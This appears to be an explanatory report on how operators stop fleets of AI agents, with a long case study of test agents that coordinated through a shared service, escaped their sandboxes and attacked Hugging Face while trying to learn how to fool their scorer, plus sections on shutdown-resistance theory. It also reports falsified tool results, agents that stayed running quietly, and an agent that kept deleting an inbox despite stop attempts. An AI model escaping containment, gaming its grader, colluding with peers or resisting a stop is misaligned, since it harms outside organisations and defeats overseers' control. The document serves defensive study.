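In the refund fleet, stopping the orchestrator would not stop the payment agents already at work. The orchestrator is an obvious target because it is one program and everyone knows where it runs, but it only gives each agent a list of 2,000 customers and waits for the results. Each agent then runs in its own process, sends its own requests to the model and uses its own credential at the bank, without going through the orchestrator.

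If staff stop only the orchestrator at 03:05, no agent receives a new list, but the 200 payment agents keep working through their current ones. An agent that has sent 12 refunds a minute since 02:00 still has 1,220 customers left and would finish at about 04:47. Together, the agents would send 244,000 more refunds.

An orphan is a program that keeps running after the program that started it has stopped. Sub-agents often become harder to stop once they are orphaned, because the orchestrator may have had the only list of them. Restarting the orchestrator can make matters worse, because it may assign new agents to customers the orphans are still paying.

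Sub-agents that start their own helpers add to the problem. If an orchestrator starts 20 agents, each of those starts 5 more, and each of those 100 starts another 5, there are 620 sub-agents. The orchestrator's list might name only the first 20.

Operators can run an orchestrator and its sub-agents as a group that the operating system can end together, but this does not reach sub-agents on other servers. They can also put the original task's number in every sub-agent's credential. The gate can then refuse all requests with that number, which also cuts off sub-agents started by other sub-agents. If operators set each sub-agent's lease to expire no later than its parent's, any sub-agents that staff fail to find will still stop when their leases expire.

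The larger networks that Tomašev and colleagues expect may have no orchestrator to stop. Agents in these networks could find one another and use or buy each other's skills directly. The researchers warn that responsibility is hard to track in such large groups and that centralised oversight may not be possible. If one of the supplier's agents had hired another company's agent, the supplier could withdraw the hired agent's access to customer data but would need the other company to stop the agent itself.

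### Immediate and controlled stops

Perez describes two of the stop categories in the machinery standard IEC 60204-1. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop first brings the machine to rest under control, then cuts the power.

An operator of agents has a similar choice. Suppose each payment agent spends half a second out of every five seconds sending a refund and recording the result. At any moment, about 20 of the 200 agents are doing this. If staff end all the processes immediately, they won't know whether the bank accepted those 20 or so refunds. In a controlled stop, the gate refuses new refunds, but those agents have two seconds to finish. The bank may receive a few more refunds this way, but the supplier will know which ones.

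Ordinary software should do this winding down, because a model asked to tidy up before stopping might well take many more actions. The supplier also needs a time limit, such as ten seconds, after which it ends the processes whether or not they have finished. If a single further action could cause serious harm, or if the agents might resist, the supplier should skip the controlled stop.

Regulators sometimes face the same choice. In March 2019, after two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration banned flights of the Boeing 737 MAX with immediate effect. Aircraft already in the air could continue to their soonest planned landing, because they could not stop immediately.

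#### Keeping a stopped system stopped

A system can also start doing harm again after it has stopped. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train for the night on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The hand brakes were too weak to hold it without the air brakes. When a fire broke out in the lead locomotive, firefighters cut its fuel and switched off electrical breakers in the cab, as railway instructions directed. With no locomotive running to supply them, the air brakes slowly lost pressure. The train rolled into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

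The supplier could make a similar mistake by shutting down every server it can find. One of those servers may run the gate that is refusing the agents' requests, and another may tell the bank which tokens to reject. Both should stay on until staff are certain no agent is left.

### How long a stop takes

The total stopping time has four parts:

stopping time = detection + decision + transmission + completion

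Detection is the time from the start of the fault until someone or something notices it. Decision is the time from then until an authorised person or program orders a stop. Transmission is the time the order takes to reach every control that must act on it. Completion is the time actions in progress take to finish.

The table assumes that each of the 1,000 agents takes 12 actions a minute until the stop reaches it. The times are only examples.

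| Part | Time | New actions by the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 10 minutes | 120,000 |
| Decision | 30 minutes | 360,000 |
| Transmission | 1 minute | 12,000 |
| Completion | 3 seconds | None, but about 600 earlier actions finish |

The fleet takes 492,000 actions after the fault begins, almost three-quarters of them while people are deciding what to do. If the supplier decided in two minutes, it would prevent 336,000 of these actions. Cutting transmission from a minute to 35 seconds, the maximum that OpenAI gives for its central service, would prevent only 5,000. OpenAI's figure covers only the time until the model's output ends, so actions already in progress may end later.

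#### Detection and decision

An alarm helps only if people understand it. At a DuPont chemical plant in Texas in 2014, the control room received several high-pressure alarms. According to Perez, the staff thought they came from a familiar problem with condensate in the pipes. The real cause was a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. The supplier's staff could similarly attribute a rise in returned refunds to customers changing banks.

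The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has reported how long it took to stop a real incident. It ran a cyber security challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. The institute says it contained the incident within roughly one hour of discovering it, which does not include the time taken to detect it. At the refund fleet's speed, 1,000 agents would take 720,000 actions in an hour, though an hour may be a respectable time for a test with few agents.

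The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agents on 20 August 2026 after several incidents of unsanctioned activity, and formal guidance will eventually replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports that an operator should always be able to halt its agents immediately when someone detects or reports an incident. Neither article gives a time limit in seconds for "immediately", so each operator has to set its own and test whether it can meet it.

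The NCSC also advises operators to make their agents' activity as easy as possible for others to trace. This could speed up detection, because the people affected may notice a problem first. According to Perez, OpenAI took four days in July 2026 to discover that its own agents were behind the attack on another company. That company had ended the attack but could not tell where it came from. If it had known whose agents they were, it could have contacted OpenAI immediately.

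The supplier can name people who may decide on their own to stop the fleet. Harshil Parikh of the software security company Checkmarx told Professional Security that someone must be able to stop an agent "immediately, without a meeting". The gate can also close automatically at a fixed threshold while people investigate.

#### Transmission and completion

Few operators can know their transmission time without measuring it. Microsoft's 2022 internal AI standard, which Perez describes, requires developers to document how to turn features off and how long the change takes to reach every endpoint. For a fleet, the slowest server matters more than the average. If 990 agents stop within two seconds and ten take a minute, the fleet's transmission time is one minute.

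An operator can estimate how many actions are in progress by multiplying the rate of new actions by the time each one takes. The 200 payment agents send 40 refunds a second. If the bank needs three seconds to accept a refund, about 120 are in progress when the stop arrives. If the bank instead collects refunds and pays them out every 30 minutes, up to 72,000 may be waiting.

The slower bank may still be better for the supplier, because staff can cancel a refund that waits for half an hour but usually can't act in time to stop a payment that arrives within three seconds. The important factor is how long an action remains reversible, and an operator can lengthen that period for its riskiest actions. For example, the supplier could ask the bank to delay refunds to newly changed account numbers until morning.

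### A fleet-wide stop, step by step

At 03:05, the supplier could stop its 1,000 agents in this order:

1. Block new starts. Staff turn off the schedule, the automatic restarts and the orchestrator's power to create agents. Otherwise new agents will appear while they are still counting the old ones.
2. Revoke access. They withdraw the credentials, cancel existing tokens and close the gate to new actions.
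3. Find every instance and sub-agent. They compare the programs running on each server with the credentials issued that night and the model provider's record of requests. If an agent appears on one list but not the others, staff have to find out why.
4. Settle actions in progress. They ask the bank about every refund that has no final result and cancel those they can.
5. Preserve evidence. They freeze the processes, then copy the agents' working memory, instructions and logs.
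6. End the processes and verify silence. They check that nothing is still acting or waiting to start.
7. Restart under set conditions, which the supplier wrote down before the night began.

Some of these steps can overlap, such as one team calling the bank while another searches the servers. Revoking access comes before the search because the supplier can refuse all payments at the gate without knowing how many agents there are. An operator without such a gate would need to keep an up-to-date list of its agents, since making one during an emergency would take too long.

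#### Settling actions in progress

No stop at any of Perez's six sites undoes messages already sent, payments already made or records already changed. Staff have to deal with each refund according to how far it has gone. They can delete a refund that is still in an agent's queue. If it was on its way to the bank when the agent stopped, they have to look up its reference number before deciding whether to send it again. If the bank has accepted the refund but not yet paid it, they can ask the bank to hold it. Once the money has reached a stranger's account, they can only try to recover it.

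Staff also need to search the schedules and message queues, because a stopped agent may leave behind tasks that another program will carry out later. Suppose the agents have scheduled an email for 08:00 to tell customers that their refunds have arrived. The email system will send it even though all 1,000 agents have been off since 03:05.

#### Preserving evidence

The supplier will need to know why the record agents read the wrong column. Some of the answer may be in the agents' working memory, which disappears when their processes end. Cutting the power also risks damaging the logs, as Perez notes. Staff should therefore revoke access first, so the agents can no longer send refunds, and then copy the memory and logs before ending the processes.

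Copying evidence takes time, so the supplier should not let it delay the stop. If the supplier cannot freeze an agent safely, it is better to lose some evidence than to let the agent keep working. Sending logs continuously to a separate computer leaves less to copy. It also prevents the agents from altering the record, provided they have no access to that computer.

#### Verifying silence

An agent that sends no messages may have stopped, or it may have lost the connection staff use to watch it. The supplier therefore has to check the systems the agents act on. The bank can report whether anyone is still using the withdrawn credentials, and the model provider can report whether requests are still arriving from the supplier's account. Staff can also send a harmless request with a withdrawn credential and confirm that the bank refuses it.

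If one of the supplier's servers does not answer, staff should assume that its agents are still running. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book treated missing information in a similar way. A driver who ran over a detonator, a small explosive warning device on the rail, had to stop and, if no further signal followed, assume danger.

How long agents must be silent before staff can treat them as stopped depends on the agents. An agent that normally acts every five seconds will have missed 12 actions after a minute of silence, which is strong evidence that it has stopped. But an agent waiting for a file could be silent for hours and then resume. Staff can declare the fleet stopped only when they have accounted for both kinds.

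#### Restarting

Conditions are a better basis for a restart than a fixed time. US authorities lifted the ban on the Boeing 737 MAX in November 2020, after specifying the corrections every aircraft needed before it could fly again. Perez notes that the original order set no date for the plane's return.

For the refund fleet, the supplier could require that:

- staff have found the cause and tested the correction on that night's records;
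- the shared list agrees with the bank about which refunds went out;
- the old queues and schedules are empty;
- the agents have new credentials, so that an overlooked copy cannot start paying again.

If the stop was a false alarm, the first condition no longer applies, but the others still do because the fleet stopped in the middle of its work.

### False orders to stop

An attacker may want to stop a fleet of agents or disable the control that stops it. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software that could reprogram the controllers responsible for a safe shutdown. According to Perez, they discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

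Agents can also obey the wrong person. In one case that Perez cites, a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. The agent did so, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges. If the supplier's agents accepted orders like this, anyone who learned the finance director's name might be able to halt the refunds or take over the fleet.

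Perez therefore recommends checking both who sent a stop order and whether that person may stop the activity. The check should run outside the agent, and the agent should not decide whether a valid order applies to it. But each extra check adds to the time it takes to decide on a stop or transmit it. The supplier could let any of the night staff pause payments, which is easy to reverse, and reserve a full stop for a few people who have to prove their identity.

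### When people depend on the agents

Broad kill switches can cut off services people need. Suppose the supplier's agents for gas leak reports use the same model as its refund agents. If the model provider stops the supplier's whole account because of the refund agents, leak reports may wait in a queue until morning. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have required developers of the largest models to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

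A broad stop can also happen because a narrower one isn't possible. The US government's June 2026 order barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. Perez reports that Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

Supporters of kill switches can reply that a stop need not be so broad. Perez proposes that an emergency order name the activity to be stopped and limit disruption to other users. A bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 would require certain developers to be able to suspend a single account or pattern of use, as well as shut down a whole system. OpenAI has also planned a tool that could halt its tests by workload, agent or task. The supplier could withdraw only the refund agents' credentials and leave the leak agents running.

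A narrow stop works only if the operator knows where the fault is. Suppose 300 of the 800 record agents are reading the wrong column and staff identify 95% of them. The other 15 would keep changing the records of up to 7,500 customers. Since all 800 use the same model and instructions, those that seem to work correctly might make the same mistake later. So the supplier should first stop all the record and payment agents, then release those it can show are working correctly.

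Narrow stops also require preparation. The supplier has to give its refund and leak agents separate credentials, and preferably separate servers, before anything goes wrong. It also needs a way to handle leak reports without any agents, such as a staffed telephone line, because the next fault may be in the leak agents.

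## The July 2026 case of agents that coordinated without permission

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. The agents acted together without permission, and OpenAI missed several chances to stop them.

OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) both appeared on 26 August. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three worked on OpenAI's premises and examined the agents' behaviour but not OpenAI's response, so OpenAI is the only source for the account of its decisions and of the shutdown.

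### Isolation with one shared service

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes and switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous requests so it could measure the models' full abilities. The agents still needed software packages, which they fetched from a service inside OpenAI's network. That service did not keep one agent's activity separate from another's.

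The hold therefore had a gap that every agent could reach. Agents noticed one another's activity on the service and used the service as a message board. They also exploited flaws in it to reach the internet.

Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July. These agents sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board.

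According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's users and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one worker to having administrator access across several groups of machines.

### How the agents came to act together

At about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, though nobody had given a common start signal.

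The next morning, another instance with the same task arrived with a much larger computing budget. The first agent shared its notes with the new one, which began assigning work to others and became the group's orchestrator, although no person had appointed it. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Agents passed parts of their work on, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received tasks that traced back to the new agent.

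The attack grew out of the success of one agent, which found a way early on 11 July to make Hugging Face's servers reveal data. A second agent repeated the result and posted it. A third posted an alert and created a place on the board to organise the work. Among the 533 agents active on the board at the time, participation in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours.

The posted result acted as an event trigger, although nobody had planned it as one. Each agent read it and decided to join. An overseer searching the messages for a start order would have found none, but a count of the agents trying to reach Hugging Face would have risen steeply.

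### What the agents were after

The agents were trying to pass the test. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. But they expected the scorer, the program that marks the test, to check the record of their actions and fail them for cheating. They aimed to learn from Hugging Face's systems how the scorer worked and how to fool it.

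They were mistaken. Hundreds of agents attacked another company largely to get past the check they expected on those records. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI's scorer did not read the records, so an agent could have received full marks by submitting the answer it already had.

OpenAI describes the motive a little differently, as an attempt to cheat by finding the solutions online. Both motives were present. The investigators used an AI model to classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labelled the main motive as understanding the scorer for about 60% of them, and as finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. If the labels are roughly right, protecting the answers better would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

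### Holds and vetoes among the agents

The agents also tried to hold one another back, labelling messages HOLD, GO, STOP and VETO to avoid interfering with each other's work on shared systems. In one team, the agent responsible for a file stopped answering. Another agent announced a countdown, waited for objections and then replaced the file. The first agent later thanked it.

Other holds failed. One agent gave the rest about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan and went ahead when none replied. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite its HOLD. A third problem arose when an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted action. At least 19 agents then began signing their messages, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

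A veto did stop one plan. An agent asked whether it should email a dataset's owner for access, another said no because this would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. Yet the agent that said no had probably joined the attack too. No gate enforced any of these rules, so they worked only when the agents chose to follow them.

### The chances to stop the agents

#### Late May

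Agents had been leaving one another notes during training since 12 May. Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed some forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not mention stopping the agents then. It was still training the research model while the board and the internet route existed, and agents running that model built the new board in July. Stopping the agents early might therefore have changed what the model learned, as well as ending a few runs.

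#### 27 June

A security tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the shared service as a message board and a route to other systems. The responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI does not give their reasons. Agents had gained administrator rights over the service a day earlier, but OpenAI describes finding evidence of this only on 5 July.

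#### 5 to 7 July

The agents' heavy use of the service made it fail late on 4 July. The next day, responders found signs of a takeover, took the service offline and withdrew the agents' credentials. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the message board, and blocked the routes it had found. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the evening of 8 July agents had a new board.

OpenAI had repaired the known flaws, but many agents again had impossible tasks and shared a service, the conditions that had led agents to look for flaws. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware at the time of the message board or its importance, although responders had identified it on 27 June.

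This second outbreak also makes it hard to say what a stop in June would have achieved. If OpenAI had stopped the run on 27 June, repaired the flaws and restarted a few days later, the agents might well have done the same again. To prevent that, staff would have had to ask, before allowing a restart, why the agents were communicating at all.

#### 12 and 13 July

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that an AI analysis had rated the most important coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended them but do not know what it was. Activity fell considerably, but the remaining agents continued the attack until Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

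Some agents that lost access went quiet but kept running, in case it came back.

#### 16 to 20 July

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool at OpenAI raised an alert about a further intrusion, this time into OpenAI's systems. Responders began stopping the active runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later.

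On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same incident. By the end of that day, OpenAI had blocked the test completely, 23 days after the decision to let the June run continue and about eight weeks after the first sighting in May.

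OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Its 30-minute rules followed in August.

### Shutting down the models

Other researchers at OpenAI could still use the models after the test was stopped. OpenAI shut the models down in stages. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved at some point in its training.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 19 July | Began stopping active runs of the test |
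| 20 July | Blocked all new runs, cut the sandboxes' outside connections and closed the shared service to them |
| By 23 July | Reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family, and locked away the models' files |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | Shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which had seen little use |

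The last checkpoint was discovered after OpenAI had reported the whole family shut down, and OpenAI stopped it six days after that report. OpenAI does not say that this checkpoint did any harm, but its late discovery is a practical reason to compare several records before declaring a stop complete.

Responders also removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the message board had used. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model had found material from the earlier intrusion and used it to regain administrator access. Ending the earlier agents' processes would not have prevented this, because the new agents needed only the material left behind.

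OpenAI's planned shutdown tool should speed up the first of these stages. It would help less with forgotten checkpoints unless OpenAI also keeps a complete list of its checkpoints.

### What the investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their text. They state that the removals did not affect their conclusions, except where they note it. They also acknowledge that their wish to keep companies willing to invite investigators influenced some of their drafting judgements.

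Their access grew from about 285 transcripts, the records of individual agents' reasoning and actions, to about 1,300 by the third visit. OpenAI later estimated that the first set covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. To test how complete the larger set was, they took 100 random messages from the board and searched for the agent that had written each one. They found the exact action behind 93 and the likely agent behind six more, and concluded that they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board from 7 to 13 July.

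The investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July and nothing about the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. They could not question the research model. They also had too much text to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running that model had taken part in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them.

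The two accounts seem to conflict about the agents' records. OpenAI found no case in which an attempt to falsify tool results had affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The investigators found false tool results in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI gave them, about 7% of the total, though all of these were small tests. The two findings may refer to different logs. Either way, an operator should not rely on an agent's own log alone.

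### Why the agents coordinated

#### Training for persistence and collaboration

OpenAI trained the research model to keep working on hard problems and to collaborate with other agents. It later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level, but more serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems also became more common, and some of them earned a reward, which made the model more likely to try again. During ExploitGym, agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board.

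This evidence fits the explanation but doesn't rule out others. OpenAI doesn't report comparing the model with a version trained without collaboration. The research model ran 95% of the attacking agents, but neither account gives the number of agents OpenAI had launched with each model. If the research model also ran 95% of all the agents, its share of the attackers wouldn't suggest that it was more likely to attack.

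In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI gave agents the software and standing instructions it uses in its products, and their tendency to break into surrounding systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Training may have made the behaviour possible, but testing the agents without that software and those instructions seems to have made it far more likely.

#### Impossible tasks

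No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks in OpenAI's own trials. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The remaining 700 tasks made up the other 7%, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

This is strong evidence that hard tasks led agents to use the board, though a better model may be able to solve some of the 198. Hard tasks cannot be the whole explanation, however. If OpenAI had spread the tasks evenly over just 20,000 agents, about 4,400 would have had an unsolved task, but only about 1,200 agents used the board.

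The scoring also gave agents no reason to give up. Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors examined the scoring, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian article that relays reporting by Fortune. An agent that admitted failure got the same mark as one caught cheating, so trying to cheat carried no extra penalty. Knox thinks this was probably one of the reasons for the behaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "Difficult tasks without a safe exit" as part of the company's explanation.

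An operator can act on this more easily than on a model's training. If a customer's bank details are missing, the supplier's payment agent should be able to mark the refund "cannot complete" and move on. An agent that must finish all 2,000 refunds to count as successful has a reason to guess an account number.

#### Influence between agents

Agents knew that the attack went beyond their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The AI analysis found that, of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 25 were acting at least partly on an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help other agents or return a favour. Some agents ran experiments because others wanted the results, even though this was likely to ruin their own chance of passing. One agreed to end its run early for this purpose, although it had a very large budget left.

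Anderson, research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, cautions in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that this evidence may come from agents that were especially easy to persuade, since agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The events of May support his caution. On 8 May, before the first note appeared, an agent with an impossible task tried on its own to reach the internet and failed.

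The agents' influence on one another probably did not start the misbehaviour, but it seems to have spread and directed it. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. Measuring the effect of influence would require giving matching groups of agents the same impossible tasks, with and without a way to communicate.

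Agents rarely influenced each other to stop. The investigators searched the transcripts for agents that tried to warn a person and found none, and only between three and six had considered it. Some of these thought it was not their task, and others saw no way to report. A reporting channel would remove the second obstacle, but nothing in this case shows that the agents would have used one.

### Lessons that the Cooperative AI Foundation drew

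Anderson draws four lessons. He published them on the same day as the two main accounts and calls them somewhat speculative.

Like Tomašev and colleagues, he argues that a group can be unsafe even if each member seems safe. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, monitoring failed because the harm was spread over tasks that each looked harmless. OpenAI's case supports the argument less strongly, because many of its agents were already trying to cheat when they found the board, but it does show that agents could do more together than alone.

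Anderson's second lesson is that many instances may go wrong in the same situation, even without a lasting shared goal. The agents on the board fit this description, since most ran the same model and had the same kind of broken task. He therefore recommends monitoring agents with a different model, preferably from a different family. Wijk and colleagues, however, had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to study agents that included copies of the same model.

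He also expects such groups to develop more ambitious goals than single agents, because an agent with an ambitious goal has more reason to recruit help. He acknowledges that the evidence from July is mixed. The agents' methods became much more ambitious, from asking for a hint to taking over another company's servers, but their goal was still to pass a test.

Anderson warns against training agents only to avoid secret cooperation. Agents that ignore one another may duplicate work or come into conflict, and agents trained to resist others may also become harder for people to correct. He describes an Anthropic experiment in which agents working on the same code with conflicting goals tried to shut one another down, sometimes with increasingly aggressive sabotage. An operator needs agents that share work through approved channels and report any request that arrives another way.

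Anderson notes that the AI Security Institute also saw instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinate without permission across separate test runs, using public code repositories. He considers this case less serious than OpenAI's. It could support OpenAI's explanation if Anthropic trains its models to work with sub-agents in a similar way, but he says this still needs confirmation.

### Later findings and disputes

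OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page with updates up to September, says that the company first treated the case mainly as a security problem. OpenAI now attributes the intrusion to models that used unacceptable strategies to solve hard tasks. This change affects who should respond to the next alert, because a security team can close a route out of a sandbox but may not notice that the test itself leads agents to look for one. OpenAI says the case is still the most severe of its kind that it has found among its models.

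According to Financiarul, by October Fortune counted the incident among more than 100 cases in which agents from major laboratories had left their test environments and attacked outside organisations. The same article says the agents attacked Hugging Face to hide their cheating. This only partly matches what Wijk and colleagues found. The agents wanted to hide their cheating from the automated scorer, but they rarely reasoned about hiding anything from people, and most joined the attack to gather information.

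People also disagree about what the case implies for larger risks. In November, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe at close to zero. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) notes that this is a personal estimate and that the investigation did not measure that probability. The count of 700 agents can't be used to estimate it either, because the count comes from a single incident in which OpenAI had deliberately switched off many safeguards.

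## Whether agents obey an order to wait or stop

An operator can close a gate or withdraw a credential without an agent's cooperation, but it still matters whether agents obey. When the supplier orders a stop at 03:05, a payment agent that disobeys keeps trying to send payments and may find a route that the supplier forgot to close. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, describes an agent run by Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence. The agent began deleting her entire email inbox and continued despite many attempts to stop it. By her account, she had to run to her computer to shut it down.

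### Why an agent might avoid a stop

In theoretical work on this problem, an agent has a goal if it chooses the actions it expects to serve that goal best. Such an agent can try to avoid being stopped even if it doesn't fear death. Suppose a payment agent's goal is to send all 2,000 of its refunds. It can't send any while it is stopped, so staying on helps with this goal, as it would with almost any other. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats co-author Stuart Russell's remark that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

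Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that this reasoning proves less than it seems to. An agent may also have the goal of respecting what people want. Staying on against orders would help with the refunds but conflict with that goal, so nobody can predict resistance without knowing an agent's goals and how much weight each one has. Thorstad mainly asks whether agents would resist a stop when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. The supplier's worry is more modest, and even occasional resistance is a problem for it.

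### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a game between a human, H, and a robot, R. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it has incomplete information about what that is. It can act at once and bypass the off switch, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it act or presses the switch. In the table, U is the action's value to the human and may be negative.

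| Robot's choice | Human presses the switch | Human does not press |
|---|---|---|
| Propose the action and wait | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that U is 10 and a 20% chance that it is −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the human always decides correctly, waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because the human blocks the action only when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or do harm.

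Both the robot's uncertainty and the human's good judgement are necessary for this result. If the human decides wrongly with probability q, the value of waiting in the example falls to:

8(1 − q) − 4q = 8 − 12q

This is more than 4 only if q is below one third. If the robot is instead 99% sure that U is 10, acting at once is worth 9.7, and waiting is better only if the human is wrong less than about 2% of the time. The more confident the robot is, the less often the human can be wrong before acting at once becomes the better choice. Sometimes that is the right behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch.

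The robot also has no reason to wait if stops come at random, because random stops carry no information about U. In this model, an operator who often stops agents without cause would give them reason to discount the next stop.

The original analysis relied on particular assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the human's mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any pattern of beliefs or mistakes and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. The game describes a design under which obeying would be rational, but neither analysis predicts what the supplier's agents will do, because nobody has built them to make this calculation.

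### The shutdown problem

Philosopher Elliott Thornley asks for an agent that does three things at once. As Thorstad summarises Thornley's paper *The Shutdown Problem*, the agent should:

- shut down when someone presses a shutdown button;
- not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button;
- otherwise pursue its goals competently.

These are difficult to achieve together, though any one of them is easy alone. For instance, a program that does no work will never interfere with its button.

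Suppose an agent can leave the button alone or tamper with it to make someone less or more likely to press it. Thornley proves that, under six assumptions, the agent will reliably lower the probability of a press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and reliably raise it if it prefers what it expects to happen after a press. Five of the assumptions concern consistent choice, such as preferring A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C. The sixth is that the agent cares only about results, not whether it tampered with the button.

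Simple arithmetic shows why usefulness and obedience can pull against each other. If V is the extra value that the agent expects from staying on, it gains this much by interfering:

(g − f) × V

For example, a payment agent might have 1,220 refunds left to send, expect a 10% chance of being stopped, and be able to cut that chance to 1% by interfering. Interfering would gain it 0.09 × 1,220, or about 110 refunds on average. An agent that counted only the next five minutes, in which it can send 60 refunds, would gain about 5. Counting all the remaining work makes the first agent better suited to a long job, but also gives it about 20 times as much to gain from avoiding a stop.

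Thorstad thinks the proposed technical solutions have a high "safety tax", meaning they make models perform worse. Whether they are worth the lost performance depends on how much resistance there would be without them, which is partly a question for experiments.

He also uses his dog to illustrate a gap in the theory. On a walk, the dog picks up something disgusting to eat, but drops it when asked. Other things being equal, it would rather eat the thing, but it can still prefer to drop it once its owner has asked. An agent might likewise treat an authorised order as a reason to stop, whatever it would have preferred without the order. Some replies to Thornley along these lines give up his sixth assumption, while others are compatible with it.

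*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) connects Thornley's shutdown problem with the off-switch game. It treats the shutdown problem as a special case of an assistance game, in which a machine helps a person whose preferences it does not fully know.

### What agents learn from interruptions

An agent that obeys today may change if it keeps learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and repeats those that earn a reward. If people often interrupt it in certain situations, it earns less reward there and may learn to avoid those situations, and so avoid being interrupted, without ever disobeying an order to stop.

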